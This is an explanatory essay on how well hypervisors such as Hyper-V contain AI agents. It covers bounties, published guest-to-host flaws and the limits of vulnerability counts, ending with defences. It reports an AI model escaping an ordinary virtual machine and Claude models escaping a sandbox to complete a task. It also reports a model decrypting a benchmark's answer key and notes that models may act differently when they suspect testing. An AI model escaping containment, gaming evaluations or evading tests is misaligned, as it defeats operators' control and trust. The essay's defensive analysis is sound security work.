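Microsoft started a bounty programme for Hyper-V in May 2017. Two months later it raised the top award from $150,000 to $250,000, according to Fortune (2017), and the top award is still the same. Microsoft sets each payment by the type of flaw and the quality of the report:

| What the flaw lets a guest do | Award |
|---|---|
| Take over the hypervisor, or escape to the host or another guest | $50,000 to $200,000, or $250,000 with a working exploit |
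| Obtain sensitive information from the host or another guest | $5,000 to $25,000 |
| Crash the host or stop it from managing its virtual machines | $5,000 to $15,000 |

Google offers the same top reward for a full escape from KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offering $250,000 for Full VM Escape*. These sums are large, so both companies evidently want to hear about such flaws first. But the advertised rewards don't show how often either company has paid them.

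Microsoft's bounty programme is meant for server hosting, as in Azure. It assumes the guest is on a separate network from the host, and that nobody opens the guest's desktop in enhanced session mode, which shares features such as the clipboard. It excludes some old virtual devices, and flaws that require Windows Sandbox fall under a different bounty. Researchers therefore have the most reason to examine the plain configurations that cloud providers use. A laptop owner who gives the agent a desktop and a shared clipboard depends on extra code that this programme doesn't pay anyone to attack, although another Microsoft programme may.

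### Hyper-V's published flaws

The guest-to-host flaws Microsoft has fixed are hard to count because its monthly lists give each flaw a title, a severity and a type, such as "elevation of privilege", but have no "guest to host" type. Accounts of particular months provide only partial information.

In one month of 2024, Microsoft fixed 60 flaws across its products, including two Critical ones in Hyper-V. According to Duo's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Windows Hyper-V Flaws*, one of the two could let an attacker with access to a guest run code on the host. In January 2025, SecurityWeek reported fixes for three Hyper-V flaws that attackers had already exploited. These were elevation-of-privilege flaws, which give an attacker more rights than they should have. They were not necessarily escapes from a guest, because an attacker may already be on the host when using such a flaw.

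In February 2026, four of Microsoft's 61 fixes were for Hyper-V, according to *Patch Tuesday February 2026* (2026), a list by the security research company STAR Labs. Microsoft knew of no attacks that used these flaws. July's flaws were more serious. *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026), from Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports of flaws, lists two Critical flaws in Hyper-V and a third in its virtual switch. The virtual switch flaw scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity, the highest that month, because an attacker with few rights could cross the virtual machine boundary and take full control of the host. The review lists none of the three as exploited.

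Two of these flaws, one from 2024 and one from July 2026, were clearly guest-to-host. The July flaw was in the virtual switch, which is device code in the parent's kernel, not part of the hypervisor. The three exploited flaws from January 2025 were also on the parent's side, in a service provider that handles communication with guests. This fits Joly and Bialek's 2018 assessment that most of Hyper-V's attack surface is in the root partition. But these are only a few cases, and most of the other flaws' titles name only Hyper-V, which could mean the hypervisor or the parent's software.

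Vulnerability labels can also mislead. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-45641* (2026) describes a Hyper-V flaw from June 2026 that Microsoft rated Critical and titled "remote code execution". The detailed score classes it as a local attack with "unchanged" scope, meaning its effects stay within the security authority of the vulnerable component. The Critical rating suggests an escape from a guest to its host, but an escape would normally change the scope, so anyone counting escapes would have to guess whether to include this flaw. Microsoft's *MSRC_CVE-2026-47652* (2026) covers another Critical flaw from the same month, with the same uninformative title.

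### What a count can show

A published escape proves that the boundary has failed at least once, and engineers can use the affected component to decide where to look next. Vulnerability totals are much harder to interpret, especially in 2026. Zero Day Initiative counted about 621 new Microsoft flaws in July, and by then the year's total already exceeded that of any other year in the past two decades. Microsoft then fixed 1,413 in October and 1,094 in November (Otto, 2026, *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*).

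Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) describes an AI system, codenamed MDASH, that helps its security team search for flaws in Windows, including Hyper-V. A company that searches harder finds more flaws, so a tenfold rise in the count would not mean that its software had become ten times worse. A count may be low only because nobody looked, and a high count may mean that fewer flaws remain.

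Some of the flaws in the count may never have been exploitable. Microsoft has added protections to Hyper-V designed to make it infeasible to exploit a flaw across virtual machines. It also tracks the attack surface automatically as the code changes, which prompts regular security reviews, and its own staff attack the boundary to test it. The July flaw shows that serious flaws still get through to released products despite these precautions.

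The number of exploited flaws isn't a good measure of danger either. Attackers were exploiting only one of November's 1,094 flaws, and it was in Outlook. Dustin Childs, who leads threat awareness at Zero Day Initiative, told readers not to take this as a drop in attacks. A smaller share of attacks now use flaws unknown to the vendor, and Childs thinks this makes sense because AI is better at working out what an update repairs than at finding and exploiting new flaws in closed-source software. If Childs is right, a Hyper-V flaw may be most dangerous just after Microsoft fixes it, on machines without the update.

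Counts of reported flaws are even less useful for comparing kinds of sandbox. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of the software used to isolate AI-written code, notes that the count for a container engine leaves out flaws in the shared kernel, which are listed under the kernel instead. A container engine can therefore have fewer listed flaws than a hypervisor and still be the weaker boundary.

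### The escape in August 2026

The security company Trail of Bits reported in August 2026 that a cyber-capable AI model had escaped from an ordinary virtual machine but not from Firecracker, a minimal one. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the prominent security writer Schneier (2026) said the whole idea "won't work". He quoted Trail of Bits' view that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface, and that even a harmless feature such as a display adds to it.

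Others attribute the result to flaws in particular software. Those flaws can be fixed, and an agent doesn't need many of the features that contained them. Developers can also run the same models against their own hypervisors and fix what they find. On this view, capable models should make virtual machines more secure over time.

The minimal virtual machine's success in containing the model is good evidence for the second reading. It also makes Schneier's verdict too broad if it covers every virtual machine, and the passage he quotes is only about off-the-shelf ones. But a fixable flaw leaves the host exposed until someone fixes it and the fix reaches the machine where the agent runs. One model's failure to leave a minimal virtual machine also doesn't guarantee that the next model will fail. *AI Code Sandboxes* reports that Firecracker published its first two escape-class advisories this year,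 though turning the more serious flaw into control of the host would take considerable further work.

The test did not use Hyper-V, so it doesn't show how well Hyper-V would have held. Hyper-V also has many optional features, and a capable agent might look for flaws like the July one in its virtual switch. On the other hand, Microsoft's engineers can search Hyper-V's source code for flaws, and an agent in a guest mostly can't. Childs' remark about closed-source software suggests that this still gives defenders some advantage, at least for flaws Microsoft hasn't yet patched. Models are improving quickly, so it would be unwise to rely on that advantage for long.

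### Established components and custom ones

Anthropic's account is more reassuring. It found three established components dependable across its products: the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp, a Linux filter that limits which system calls a program can make. The part that failed was a proxy Anthropic built itself, which let files leave through an approved address.

Other failures were also in Anthropic's own code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several flaws in Claude Code, three of which allowed code from a project to run before the user had agreed to trust it. Anthropic fixed each of these by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or running the project's settings. It now advises developers to treat opening a project as they would a request from the internet.

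Before launching code execution in claude.ai, Anthropic concentrated its review on the newer components it had built around gVisor. It reasoned that skilled attackers had spent far longer on hypervisors and system-call filters than on anything a product team had just written. This priority seems right for most teams, because few people have tried to break a new proxy or permission system.

Anthropic's and Trail of Bits' accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic was describing products in everyday use, where most agents are trying to finish somebody's work, while Trail of Bits was testing whether a model with hacking skills could get out. A hypervisor could be dependable in the first situation and still fail in the second. Anthropic has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, but it doesn't explain how that sandbox was built.

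### An agent's inclination to overstep

Most agents aren't told to escape, so it also matters how often they cross a boundary on their own initiative. Anthropic has seen a Claude model identify the benchmark it was running on so that it could decrypt the answer key. A developer could measure this inclination by giving a model tasks inside a deliberately weak sandbox and counting how often it accesses anything outside. This wouldn't measure the strength of a boundary, which Trail of Bits' test came closer to doing.

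An operator needs to know both how often an agent tries to leave its sandbox and how often the boundary stops it. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 jobs that each tempt the agent to leave, with a boundary that stops 99% of attempts, an agent that tried in 20% of the jobs would make 2,000 attempts and succeed in about 20. One that tried in 2% would make 200 attempts and succeed in about 2. If the boundary stopped nothing, the second agent would still escape 200 times.

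These numbers are only an illustration, and a real boundary doesn't fail at random. A model that can find a flaw in it may get through every time it tries.

A model that rarely oversteps its boundaries in tests may do so more often in real use, since it may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. A low rate of unprompted overstepping also gives little assurance about how a model will behave when an attacker or a deceived user supplies the instructions, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

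A second model can catch some of these mistakes. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, approves or blocks commands in place of the user. Anthropic says it wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and stops about 83% of overeager actions. Because the rest still get through, Anthropic treats the classifier as an addition to a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

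### Published defences

The easiest defence is to remove devices and features the agent doesn't use. Both Schneier and those who disagree with him have reason to recommend this, since removing a feature also removes any flaw in it that could let the agent out. For example, if a mediating layer on the host makes the website agent's network connections, the agent's virtual machine doesn't need a network card, and a flaw in the virtual switch is much less likely to matter.

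The owner should also install updates quickly, because a fix helps attackers find the flaw. Microsoft can repair its own online services without involving customers, but its advisory for another flaw this year, *CVE-2026-45607 Windows Hyper-V Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, states that customers have to act. With more than a thousand fixes in some months, few companies can examine each one before installing it. For July, Zero Day Initiative advised testing and deploying the virtual switch fix quickly, and a company that runs agents in Hyper-V would do well to prioritize such fixes. The guest's kernel also needs updates, because it protects any limits the owner has set inside the guest.

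Short-lived machines limit how long an attack lasts. Code that Claude runs in claude.ai gets a file system that is deleted when the session ends, along with anything hostile in it. The website owner could likewise start every job from a clean copy of the virtual machine. This doesn't prevent an escape during the job, or help with anything the owner carries over to the next one. Anthropic warns that hostile text may survive in an agent's memory, its instruction files or a shared workspace, and return each time the agent starts. The owner should check those as carefully as the finished website.

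Keeping credentials out of the guest protects them even if the agent takes over the whole guest. But an attacker who reaches the host may find them there, so the host should hold as few as possible, with narrow permissions. For remote tools that nobody has reviewed, Anthropic suggests a first run on fake data, so that a hostile tool gets no real data.

The riskiest work, such as testing a model that is good at finding security flaws, should run on a dedicated physical machine. An agent that escaped its virtual machine would then reach a host with no passwords, no other guests and no monitoring software to disable. Separate hardware also removes the leaks through shared processors that Baker warned about in 2007. It costs more, and it doesn't restrict the agent's network access, so the owner still needs egress controls on a different machine that the agent can't change.
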